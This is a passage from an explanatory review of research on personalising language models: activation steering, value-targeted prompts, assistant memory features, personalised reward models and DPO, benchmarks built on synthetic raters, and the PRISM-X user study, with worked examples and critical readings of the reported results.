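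*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the contrast from ordinary conversation instead of ratings. When a user responds to an answer with "show the derivation" or "make it shorter", the method subtracts the activations for the first answer from those for the revised one, then averages the differences over many sessions. A single correction may concern only the task at hand, but a change that the same person keeps requesting should remain in the average.

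They tested this on 40 simulated users, which were language models prompted to act as particular people. On new topics, the best setting raised the Elo score, a rating based on head-to-head wins, from 1364 to 1605, equivalent to winning about 80% of comparisons with the unsteered model. Wang and colleagues had built the simulated users from LinkedIn profiles, which describe people's careers and biographies but not their preferences about chatbot answers. The language model playing each user had to generate those preferences, and another language model with the same profile judged the results. The vectors may therefore have recovered the preferences a model generates for an accountant or a nurse.

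### Selecting the values that bear on a question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared prompting, steering and light fine-tuning. Their profiles came from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans, who rated how similar they were to the people described in 57 short portraits. They selected 152 profiles, eight for each of Schwartz's 19 values, that differed from one another as much as possible, so the average results do not describe a typical population.

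The study also needed questions whose answers would depend on a person's values. Language models wrote 1,501 first-person dilemmas, each setting two values against each other, and three further models checked that both sides were defensible. Most of these dilemmas supplied material for steering and fine-tuning, and the final evaluation used 132 others, one for each pair of values. With 152 profiles, that made 20,064 answers per method.

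A full profile contains much that is irrelevant to any one question, so the researchers had a language model judge how relevant each value was. They then computed a score for each value v:

s(v) = u(v) × r(v)

Here u(v) is how far the user ranks the value above or below their own average, and r(v) is its relevance to the question, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest scores become the targets. Suppose the participant with the residency has a u of 1.5 for achievement, 1.3 for self-direction, 1.2 for resources and 0 for caring, and that r is 0.5 for resources and 1 for the others. The scores are 1.5, 1.3, 0.6 and 0, so the model would aim for achievement and self-direction, as it did in the experiment. Caring is central to the dilemma but isn't a target, because this participant ranks it no higher than their own average.

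The targeted prompt names the two chosen values and up to two relevant values that the user ranks below average, which the model should play down. For steering, the researchers built one vector per value and added the two for the chosen values. For light fine-tuning, they used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra weights. They trained one set per value with DPO. The nineteen sets can serve any user, so this method involves no training on individuals either.

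A language model then rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own priorities, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It also gives a score for logical quality from another language model.

| What the model received | Match with the user's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
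| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Steering vectors | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Light fine-tuning | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering vectors and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Light fine-tuning and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics added almost nothing. The targeted prompt did about as well as fine-tuning and better than the full profile, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh take as evidence that selecting the relevant values matters more than supplying all of them. But in another experiment, when the targeted prompt named only the two relevant values to favour and not those to play down, its score fell from 0.363 to 0.295 on a smaller set of answers, about the level of the full profile. The targeted prompt's advantage apparently came from also naming the values to play down.

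On Llama, combining methods worked best, but this result only partly held on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. There, the targeted prompt alone scored 0.541, and adding steering raised the score only to 0.543 while cutting logical quality from 3.49 to 2.74. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the researchers could test only prompts, the targeted prompt scored 0.354, the full profile 0.214 and demographics 0.067.

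All three models also matched some users better than others. With the targeted prompt on Gemini, the match was 0.42 for people whose top value was universal concern and 0.26 for those who put dominance first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that models already lean towards caring, cautious answers, which makes them harder to steer towards power or status.

The answers to the residency question illustrate the lower scores for logic. With the targeted prompt, the model recommended going and added that arrangements for the neighbours seemed to be in place, although the request had mentioned only a possible scramble. With steering alone, it mentioned neither the neighbours nor the twins, and warned obscurely that success might propel the person "into a new orbit".

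Since language models did nearly all the measuring, Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked them against people. In one study, 52 participants rated logical quality and were more lenient than the automatic judge. They gave fine-tuning with the targeted prompt 3.88, while the judge gave it 3.41. In another, 51 participants rated how strongly answers expressed particular values. They rated the targeted values 4.62 out of 6 with the targeted prompt and 4.44 with no description of the user, so readers could detect the change, but it was small. The researchers did not test the stronger methods in this way or ask whether people would prefer answers that match their values.

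Such dilemmas are also rare in practice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that 92 of 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot conversations sought personal advice, and 23 of those 92 involved a conflict between values. More conflicts may emerge later in a conversation.

### Custom instructions and memory in current assistants

The big assistants personalise mainly by keeping information about the user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes two ways to do this, custom instructions and memory. In custom instructions, users write what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, these apply to all chats at once and can be up to 1,500 characters long on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others.

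Memory is closer to an inferred profile. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved details, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The newer version continually updates a summary of relevant context, which the user can read and correct. This summary may omit some of what ChatGPT remembers, and the list of sources beneath a response may not include everything that shaped it. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to train the models that everyone uses, unless the user turns that setting off.

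Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has memory on by default on its Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic says Claude remembers things such as how a user likes to communicate and work, their projects, and the people in their life. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports that users can view these memories by topic and edit them. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, race, religion, politics or gender identity. Users can opt in to most of these, but Claude never stores some details, including criminal history and immigration status. The default would exclude much of the demographic prompt that Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested, though their results suggest that little would be lost by leaving those details out.

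### What a text profile gets right and wrong

A user can read a text profile and object to it, which is hardly possible with a vector of several thousand numbers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people see and edit their inferred profiles. An edit should also change the predictions in the way a reader would expect. When the researchers gave a language model two profiles and the two sets of predictions produced from them, it matched them correctly in 80 to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. They had picked the profiles whose predictions differed most, so the effects of subtler edits may be less predictable.

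A text description also loses information, about a quarter of it in the datasets with human raters. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly asks for missing steps but never states a rule such as "derivations before intuition". A summary may express only part of what this person wants. Style is especially hard to summarise. Sorensen and colleagues used a small dataset to test predictions of the written reasons people gave for their opinions. Past examples improved the predictions, but profiles did not improve them significantly. Some people began every explanation with the same phrase, a habit that an example would preserve but a list of values would miss.

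The more serious weakness is false generalisation. Different values can explain the same few ratings, and the encoder has to choose among them. Sorensen and colleagues allowed it to speculate as long as its list was exhaustive, and asked it for general beliefs that could apply to other situations. A wrong guess from ratings of offensive jokes could therefore affect advice about a residency. An inferred profile can stereotype a person much as a demographic label can, by attributing to them whatever usually accompanies the few things the model knows. The user can read the profile and delete a false statement, but is less likely to notice that something important is missing.

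## Training reward models and language models on individual raters

Prompts and steering vectors adapt a model that developers have already trained for everybody. Developers can instead keep the rater's identity in the training data, so that the model learns both what raters have in common and what each of them wants. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe one of the simplest ways to do this. The reward that rater h gives to response y after prompt x is a weighted sum:

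r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, the reward features, which describe the response and are the same for every rater. The list w_h contains one weight per feature for rater h, negative where the rater dislikes the feature. The dot means that we multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Bradley-Terry then gives the probability of a choice:

P(A ≻ B | x, h) = σ( w_h · [φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)] )

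Suppose there are two features, concision and warmth, and response A is one point more concise than B and one point less warm, so the difference is (1, −1). A rater with weights (1.5, 0.5) has a reward gap of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and so a 73% chance of preferring A. A rater with weights (0.2, 1.4) has a gap of −1.2 and a 23% chance. A model that used their average weights, (0.85, 0.95), would predict 47.5% for both, which is off by about 25 percentage points for each rater.

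If a developer has to show both raters the same response, B is the better choice and will be preferred 52% of the time. If the developer knows which rater is asking and shows A to the first and B to the second, the figure rises to 75%.

The example calls its features "concision" and "warmth", but the features in the real model have no names. Barreto and colleagues replaced the last layer of a small language model with one output per feature, and trained these outputs together with every rater's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Raters only had to choose between responses, not explain their choices. The number of features has to be limited, because with too many the model can become a separate reward model for each rater, and no single rater provides enough data to train one.

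The features a reward model learns depend on whether its training data identifies who gave each rating. Barreto and colleagues also took an ordinary pooled reward model, kept its learned features, and fitted a new last layer to each person. This did no better than the pooled model. When half the raters like a feature and half dislike it, their choices cancel out in pooled training, so the pooled model probably doesn't learn to compute that feature well.

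### Fitting the weights of a new rater

For a rater who took no part in training, the developer freezes the features and fits only that rater's weights. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It is quick and reliably finds the best weights.

Suppose a new rater sees four pairs of responses that differ only by one point in concision, and picks the more concise response three times. The best-fitting weight for concision is ln(3/1), or 1.1. The rater also sees three pairs that differ only by one point in warmth and picks the warmer response twice, which gives a weight of ln(2/1), or 0.7. For responses A and B from before, the predicted gap is 0.4, so the predicted probability that this person prefers A is 60%.

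Seven comparisons are too few to estimate the weights reliably, though. If the rater had picked the warmer response once instead of twice, the weight for warmth would be −0.7 and the prediction 86%. If they had picked the more concise response all four times, the best-fitting weight would be infinite. Developers therefore need to constrain the weights, for example with a penalty on large values or a good starting point.

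Barreto and colleagues tested the method on synthetic raters, which are formulas that choose between responses according to preferences the researchers have set. Given ten comparisons from a new synthetic rater, the model correctly predicted the rater's other choices about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. The choices depended on features such as the number of adverbs, so a language model's general knowledge of what people like would have helped little.

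Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used the same linear form with real people. After ten answers from a person, their system's responses won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default responses. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the gain came from fitting the individual. That could be measured by comparing the system with a model equally optimised for the average person.

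A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between more raters and more comparisons from each. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With m raters and n comparisons from each, and m large, the bound is approximately:

√( 2g · (V_within / n + V_between) / m )

V_within is how much the model's loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same rater, V_between is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater, and g depends only on how confident we want to be. More comparisons per rater reduce only the V_within term, whereas more raters reduce both terms. If the two variances are equal, 1,000 raters with ten comparisons each give a bound about a third as large as 100 raters with 100 each.

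By this measure, the best use of a budget is to collect one comparison from each of as many raters as possible. But a developer who wants to serve those particular raters needs enough comparisons from each to fit their weights. PRISM has many raters and few comparisons from each, so it is much better suited to learning features than to fitting individual raters' weights.

The simplest way to use a personal reward model is to generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 responses per prompt. As the number of responses grew, the synthetic raters more often preferred the one scored highest by the personalised model to the one scored highest by the pooled model.

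### Hidden variables, prototypes and a learned starting point

The linear form was not the first attempt. In 2024 Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which treats the rater's preferences as a hidden variable, z. A network called an encoder takes some of a rater's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z, and the reward model then takes z as an extra input. Training minimises:

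E_z[ −log σ( r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z) ) ] + KL( q(z | ratings) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the usual loss, averaged over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The second penalises q for moving away from a fixed starting distribution p, which keeps z from depending too heavily on a few ratings. The model needs no further fitting for a new rater, because the encoder computes z from their comparisons in one pass. But this works only if the encoder has learned from other raters what a few comparisons imply about a rater's preferences.

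PAL, another method from 2024, describes each rater as a mixture of a few prototype users, with positive weights that sum to one. If the prototypes were the two raters above, everyone would lie somewhere on the line between (1.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 1.4). A few ratings are enough to place someone on that line. But the model could not represent a person who dislikes warmth, whatever choices they made, because neither prototype dislikes it.

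Linear feature models largely replaced these two designs in 2025. Bose and colleagues proposed the same architecture as the Barreto and Shenfeld groups, calling it LoRe. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the weighted sum but changed how the weights are trained. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns initial weights that can be adapted to any rater's preferences with a few comparisons.

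Training runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the algorithm copies the shared starting weights for each rater and uses a tenth of that rater's data to move the copy a step towards the rater's choices. In the outer loop, it checks how well the adjusted copy predicts the choices in the other nine tenths, then changes the shared starting weights and the features so that the next adjustment will work better.

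For one comparison, the inner step is:

w ← w + α · (1 − p) · [φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)]

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, and α is the step size, so less probable choices move the weights further. Suppose the starting weights are the average ones, (0.85, 0.95), the step size is 0.5, and a new rater picks A over B. The model had given that choice a probability of 47.5%, so the weights move to about (1.11, 0.69), and the probability rises to 60%. If a logistic regression were fitted to this one choice without regularisation, its weights would grow without limit.

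Cai and colleagues also gave more weight in the outer loop to raters whom the adjusted model still predicts badly, so that training does not just favour the majority. In tests on PRISM, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points when they replaced the learned starting point with separate training for each rater, and by about 0.3 points when they removed the extra weight.

### A judge that writes its own criteria

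All of these methods represent a person as one fixed list of numbers, but what someone wants can depend on the situation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who may want brevity while driving and expressive answers in a casual chat. Its reward model is a language model that writes out its judgement. The model receives some of a rater's past comparisons, any stated preferences and the new prompt. It then describes what the rater probably wants in this situation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each response against them.

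Training had three stages. In the first, OpenAI's o3 wrote example judgements, which the researchers filtered and then trained Llama models to imitate. The second was reinforcement learning. A model earned one point for giving the higher score to the response the rater had preferred, and up to half a point if its criteria covered the rater's stated preferences, as judged by another language model. The model learned to infer these preferences from the rater's choices, so it can also infer the preferences of people who never stated any. The third stage added progressively harder cases.

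P-GenRM can also spend more computation on each judgement. It writes several independent sets of criteria for the same rater and averages the scores. It sorts raters into 50 prototypes, finds the raters most similar to this one within the same prototype, scores the response as each of them would, and adds the average of their scores to the rater's own score.

On a filtered version of PRISM, a single judgement by the 8-billion-parameter model matched the rater's choice 65.3% of the time. Using 16 sets of criteria for the rater increased this to 66.7%, and adding eight similar raters increased it to 68.1%. But using 32 sets for the rater and no similar raters gave 67.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Using eight similar raters without any criteria for the rater gave only 57.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeated attempts to work out what the rater wants, and similar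 raters mainly replaced some of those attempts with a method that required less computation.

### Personalised DPO

DPO, which needs no separate reward model, can also take a rater's identity into account. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with a user embedding, a short sequence of learned vectors that the model processes as if they were extra words before the prompt. If the rater has written a self-description, the model receives that text too, so the learned vectors need to capture only what the description leaves out.

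The simplest version gives each rater a shared part and a personal part:

e_i = e_0 + o_i

The vector e_0 is common to all raters, and o_i is rater i's offset. Another version makes each rater's embedding a weighted mixture of a few shared vectors, so each rater adds only a few weights. This applies the prototype idea to the input of the language model.

The loss follows from the same steps as ordinary DPO, with the rater u added throughout. The term that depended only on the prompt now depends on the rater as well, but it still cancels, because the same rater judged both responses. This leaves a reward gap between the preferred response A and the rejected response B:

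m(u) = β log( π(A | x, u) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x, u) / π₀(B | x) )

Minimising −log σ( m(u) ) would be enough to fit the raters in the dataset. Personalised DPO adds a second term, for a generic user whose embedding is e_0:

L = −E[ α log σ( m(u) ) + (1 − α) log σ( m(0) ) ]

Each comparison trains the model twice, once with the rater identified and once with no rater specified. A number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two, and α = 0 gives pooled training.

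The generic term trains the model to work with e_0 alone, which is what new users get until the system has more information about them. Without this term, we could subtract any vector from e_0 and add it to every offset without changing any rater's embedding, and hence the loss, but the output for a new user could be nonsense. In the version built from mixtures, leaving out the term would mean that no training example used the generic user's weights.

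The generic user has the same faults as a model trained on pooled ratings. With the two raters who prefer short and long answers 90% of the time, the personal terms are trained toward gaps of +2.2 and −2.2, while the generic term is trained toward zero. When raters split unevenly, a new user gets what the majority preferred. Adapting the model to that user also takes more work than with a linear reward model, because fitting a new offset requires training through the whole language model. Cai and colleagues mention FSPO, a 2025 method that tries to speed up this step by combining DPO with the kind of learned starting point they use for rewards.

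### When raters are too alike

A system that learns its features from raters can learn only features that affect those raters' choices. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to determine exactly how varied the raters have to be. In this setting, a fixed group of users take turns asking questions and choosing among responses, and after each choice the system refits the shared features and every user's weights. Regret is the reward that users lose when the system's top-ranked response is not the best one for them. Ideally, the total regret stays below some fixed amount however long the system runs.

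The condition concerns errors in the learned features. Let g be the difference between the learned and true features of a response, and let λ_i be user i's weights. The error changes user i's reward by λ_i · g. Kang requires that, for any error that changes what the system recommends, the average of (λ_i · g)² over users and responses stays above some positive number, so that every such error affects somebody's choices. It is sufficient, though not necessary, that the users' weights span the feature space. The weights (1.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 1.4) do so for concision and warmth. If everyone's weights were multiples of (1, 1), an error that added a point of concision and removed a point of warmth would change nobody's reward.

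To prove that diversity is enough, Kang assumes that each user's best response beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, so a wrong recommendation causes at least a fixed loss. Diversity then ensures that any model making such a mistake also predicts users' choices worse than the true model does, by at least a fixed amount. Because the language model stays close to its reference version, this difference persists in the data that the system gathers about its own responses. The chance that a wrong model still fits the data best therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

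Kang also states the converse, that without diversity the total regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The argument uses two possible truths under which the predicted choices are almost the same but the best responses differ, so a learner has to keep incurring regret to tell them apart.

This half of the result is hard to reconcile with the assumptions. An error that changes no user's reward cannot change which response is best for any of those users, and given the minimum margin, neither can a sufficiently small change in rewards. The assumptions therefore seem to rule out the case in which diversity fails. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance reaches its fast rate without assuming diversity. The online simulation doesn't resolve this, because its ten users met the condition.

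Diversity among the original raters clearly matters for newcomers, however. If all the original raters have weights of (1, 1), they are indifferent between A and B, and their choices contain no information about trading concision against warmth. A newcomer with weights (1.5, 0.5) cares about that trade, but fitting new weights to frozen features can't help them if the features don't separate the two qualities.

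### How well these models predict real raters

Kang describes the evidence for personalised reward models as mixed, and the published results on PRISM support this. Cai and colleagues used 1,287 of its raters, trained on half of them, and tested on new comparisons from both halves. Zhang and colleagues used a version of PRISM that earlier researchers had filtered to keep cases where personal taste should matter. The two columns below therefore can't be compared with each other, but each has its own pooled baseline.

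| Reward model | Cai and colleagues, PRISM | Zhang and colleagues, filtered PRISM, 8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| Hidden user variable (VPL) | 64.3% | 58.3% |
| Prototype mixture (PAL) | 61.5% | 56.7% |
| Linear features (LoRe) | 63.0% | not tested |
| Written persona, fine-tuned (SynthesizeMe) | 64.4% | 62.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | not tested |
| P-GenRM | not tested | 65.3% |
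| P-GenRM with extra computation | not tested | 68.1% |

None of the earlier personalised methods beat the pooled model in either column. Meta Reward Modeling beat it by half a point, or by 0.9 points with a newer underlying reward model that the baselines did not use. A general-purpose reward model not trained on PRISM scored 59.5%, so learning what PRISM's raters have in common added about five points, and learning how they differ added about half a point. Some of that half point may not come from personalisation, because the inner loop took a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, which probably left each rater's weights close to the shared starting point.

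P-GenRM beat the pooled baseline by two points with a single judgement and by almost five with extra computation. However, the baseline returns a score immediately, while P-GenRM writes out its reasoning first and had much more elaborate training. The main comparison does not include a judge trained the same way as P-GenRM but without the rater's history, so some of the lead may come from better reasoning about responses in general.

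More data per person helps only a little. Cai and colleagues also trained on a dataset of Reddit post summaries, using 100 comparisons from each rater instead of a handful. The pooled model scored 67.8%, LoRe 68.3% and Meta Reward Modeling 68.8%. All 40 raters were judging summaries, and tastes may differ less on that task than in open conversation.

Average accuracy can hide raters whose preferences a model predicts poorly. In the PRISM test, Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy on the raters it was trained on was 37.9% for the worst tenth, which is worse than guessing, 43.4% for the worst fifth and 52.8% for the worst half. Cai and colleagues take such raters to be hard to learn, perhaps because their preferences are unusual. But each rater had few test comparisons, so accuracy will have been low for some by chance. If a model were right 65% of the time for every rater, and each rater had ten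 test comparisons (about half the number the median PRISM participant supplied), chance alone would put accuracy at 37% for the worst tenth, 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half. The real numbers of comparisons varied, so the match is only approximate, but the PRISM figures give little reason to think that the model predicts some people's preferences worse than others'.

If PRISM's raters are no more consistent than the people who repeated comparisons from their own ChatGPT history, even a perfect model of each person would predict only about 80% of their choices. Better personalisation could narrow the gap between 65% and 80%, but so could a better pooled model.

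### Benchmarks with constructed preferences

Researchers who find real ratings too few or too noisy can construct the preferences themselves. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of points that this user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed these points and another written to avoid them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher. The best result was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash itself, on questions about lifestyle and personal development.

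Gemini's 75.94% comes from the main test, in which the models received no information about the user, so it could only have been judging which answer was better for people in general. Ma and colleagues intended the two answers to be equally good apart from the personal points. Human annotators gave both high marks, but they rated the preferred answers 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. Some of the 75.94% probably reflects this difference in general quality.

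Adding the user's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of points the user would probably want, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. With the true list, accuracy was nearly perfect, so the difficulty is evidently in inferring what a person wants from their past questions rather than in applying the list.

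Five fine-tuned models (the pooled baseline and four personalised methods) scored between 49% and 68% on the same benchmark. The benchmark is not quite a fair test of the personalised methods, because it has only one question per user and most of these methods are built to learn from several.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether a high benchmark score predicts a useful reward model. They trained a small language model with each of six reward models, then compared the ranking of the resulting language models with the reward models' ranking on the benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks, one of them the filtered PRISM. With only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The new benchmark may be an improvement, but none of the three has been shown to predict which reward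 model a developer should use.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) also uses constructed raters. It collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them with ten existing reward models. Each synthetic rater is a random mixture of the ten, so a rater with 80% of its weight on one reward model and 20% on another will mostly prefer the responses that the first scores highest. These raters disagree far more than language models prompted with personas do. A single response won a majority of their votes on only about half the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for the personas.

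The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a few examples of each synthetic rater's choices and measured how much the rater liked its new responses. Examples of preferred responses helped most. Rejected responses also helped, even when falsely labelled as preferred, because stronger models had written them and Llama improved by imitating them. A model that does better with examples than without them has therefore not necessarily been personalised. Using examples from similar synthetic raters brought only a small further gain.

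Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their synthetic raters behave like people. They compare the benchmark to ImageNet, an image-recognition test that was artificial, though progress on it still carried over to real applications. There are several reasons to doubt that scores on synthetic raters carry over in the same way.

One problem with simulated raters is that they often have the same mathematical form as the method being tested. Barreto and colleagues' raters choose by a weighted sum of 13 features, and PersonalLLM's by a weighted sum of ten reward models. A linear feature model with enough features can represent such a rater exactly, but nobody knows whether it can represent a person. PersonalLLM's raters are even simpler. With the settings in its main experiments, the squares of a rater's ten weights add up to 0.7 on average, so a single reward model usually dominates. A method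 could do well just by identifying which one.

Synthetic raters can also disagree much more than people do. In the experiments of Barreto and colleagues, each rater either likes or dislikes each feature. When liking and disliking are equally likely, every rater has an exact opposite, so a pooled model cannot beat guessing on any comparison and personalisation looks indispensable. On PRISM, the pooled model is right 64% of the time because real raters share many preferences, which leaves a personalised model at most 36 percentage points to gain.

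The synthetic raters in both studies apply their formula without error, so all ten comparisons are reliable evidence, whereas a person's ten may include a careless click, a choice between two equally good answers, and a judgement the person would have reversed the next day.

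## Whether people prefer the model trained on their own ratings

The most direct test of personalised training is to bring raters back to try a model trained on their own ratings. Kirk and colleagues did this in PRISM-X, where 530 returning participants from 52 countries compared four models without knowing which was which.

### Four models in a blind comparison

Three of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The generic model was Llama as Meta released it, already tuned on Meta's preference data. The researchers made the pooled model by training Llama further with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. They trained the personalised model on the same ratings, but used the personalised DPO loss and gave each participant ten learned vectors.

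The prompted model had no extra training and received a written description of the participant instead. Each participant got one of four versions at random. The model was either Llama 8B or Llama 70B, and the description either gave only the participant's demographics or added their own statement of how a model should behave and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their past conversations and choices.

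Participants went through four rounds. Three rounds repeated PRISM's three kinds of conversation, and one was about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round, participants wrote one prompt, saw a response from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, scored them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The researchers shuffled the models' positions on the screen and told every model to answer in about 50 words.

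Comparing the pooled model with the generic one measures the effect of training on PRISM's ratings, while comparing the personalised model with the pooled one measures the effect of also including each rater's identity in the training.

### What the ratings added and what identity added

| Model | Favourite after one response | Rating compared with the generic model | Weekly price compared with the generic model |
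|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The personalised model came first on every measure in the table, but the pooled model had three quarters of its advantage over the generic model in ratings and two thirds in first choices. The personalised model's remaining lead of 1.46 points in ratings was statistically significant, but its lead in the final rankings was not (p = 0.31). Participants ranked it above the pooled model 51% of the time, and ranked each of the two above the generic model nearly 60% of the time.

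Even the 1.46-point gap may be an overestimate. Server failures and similar errors interrupted 6.7% of conversations and affected the pooled model more than the others. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The main analysis corrects for this statistically, but Kirk and colleagues also report the ratings with the affected data removed. The gap between the personalised and pooled models is 0.9 points without the failed conversations, 0.7 without any round that contained a failure, and 0.4 without any participant who had one. The standard error is about 0.7 points, so none of these gaps differs clearly from zero. The gap in first choices hardly changes when the failures are removed, but it was only borderline significant before.

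After participants had seen one response from each model, the one they said felt most personalised to them was also their favourite in 79.4% of rounds. They rated the pooled model, which had no information about them, 5.5 points above the generic model for seeming to know their preferences. They rated the prompted model, which had a description of them, 3.9 points below the generic model. People seem to attribute knowledge of their preferences to whichever model they like, so their feeling that a model is personalised is poor evidence that it is.

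Most of the gain, then, came from training on PRISM's ratings, and little came from tailoring the model to the individual. It is less clear whether the diversity of the raters produced that improvement, because no model in the experiment was trained on ratings from a narrower group. PRISM's responses also came from 21 models, 12 of them commercial, so Llama may have improved partly by imitating better-written responses.

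The evidence for the second part also has a gap, because the personalised model differed from the pooled one in more than the information it had about the participant. It had extra vectors and a loss that gave half its weight to a generic user. The experiment did not include a model running with another participant's vectors, which would have shown whether the small advantage depended on having the right person's. The experiment also tested personalisation with few comparisons per person, all two years old.

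### Longer answers

Despite the 50-word instruction, first responses averaged 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the generic model and 355 from the two tuned models. Each additional 100 characters made participants 1.57 times as likely to pick a response. At that rate, the tuned models' extra 49 characters would make participants about 1.25 times (1.57^0.49) as likely to pick them as the generic model. The actual figure for the pooled model was 1.31. The prompted model's responses were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which would make participants 0.82 times as likely to pick them. The actual figure was 0.80.

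Kirk and colleagues repeated their analyses with length held constant. In the first two results columns below, a value of 1.46 means participants were 1.46 times as likely to choose the model as the generic one. The arrow points from the original estimate to the one with length held constant.

| Model | First choice | Ranked first at the end | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | +5.78 → +3.26 |
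| Pooled | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.60 → 1.19 | +4.33 → +2.54 |
| Prompted | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 1.00 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

The personalised model kept a significant advantage over the generic model on all three measures. The pooled model kept a significant advantage in the final rankings and the ratings but not in first choices. The prompted model's disadvantage remained significant only in the ratings.

A comparison with the generic model cannot establish that individual personalisation does more than lengthen the text, because the personalised model also learned everything that could be learned from the pooled ratings. The researchers take the personalised model's results to suggest that it does, but that model has no advantage over the pooled model in the final rankings. It keeps a small advantage in first choices, as one would expect when the two models' first responses were equally long.

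Controlling for length is most reliable for first choices. People talk more to a model they like, so a long conversation can be a result of the preference as well as a cause. Holding its length constant may therefore remove part of a real effect. The length of the first response does not have this problem, because the model wrote it before the participant had reacted to anything. Developers might get much of the pooled model's early advantage by raising the word limit.

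### Why the prompted model came last

The result for the prompted model is limited evidence against custom instructions and memory, which work in much the same way. Kirk and colleagues warn that they used small open models and did not optimise the prompts, and that prompting probably works better with the strongest models.

The appendix gives another reason for caution, because participants rated the prompted model 6 points lower on Llama 70B than on Llama 8B, a bigger gap than the personalised model's advantage over the generic one. The type of description made almost no difference. (A footnote gives mean ratings of 52 for demographics and 59 for the fuller profile, but these figures match the split by model size, so the labels are probably wrong.) The 8B version averaged about 58 points, compared with about 59 for the generic model, which was the same Llama 8B without a description. Adding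 a description to the same model therefore seems to have done little harm but not to have helped. Most of the prompted model's deficit came from the 70B version, perhaps because it kept more strictly to the word limit.

The profiles may also have been less individual than the researchers intended. GPT-4o's instructions included a sample profile of a "mature male" who values "collaborative principles" and likes clear, factual, neutral answers. The only real profile printed in the paper describes a retired man in nearly the same terms. Either the researchers based the sample on him, or GPT-4o copied from the sample when it wrote his profile. His own statement was about the value of teamwork and did not mention how a model should write.

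The trained user representation was cheaper to run because it took up ten tokens of input, compared with an average of 175 for the demographic description and 581 for the fuller one. That saving matters to a company with millions of users, but the company would also have to collect ratings from each of them.

### When the question reveals the taste

The small gap between personalised and pooled training may mean that people want much the same things from a model or, as Kirk and colleagues point out, that participants' prompts already reveal their tastes. Suppose that people who ask about prayer mostly like devotional answers and people who ask about evolution mostly like secular ones. A pooled model can learn to fit the answer to the question, which satisfies both groups without information about who is asking. If PRISM's participants came back with the same interests, the pooled model may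 have been partly personalised already.

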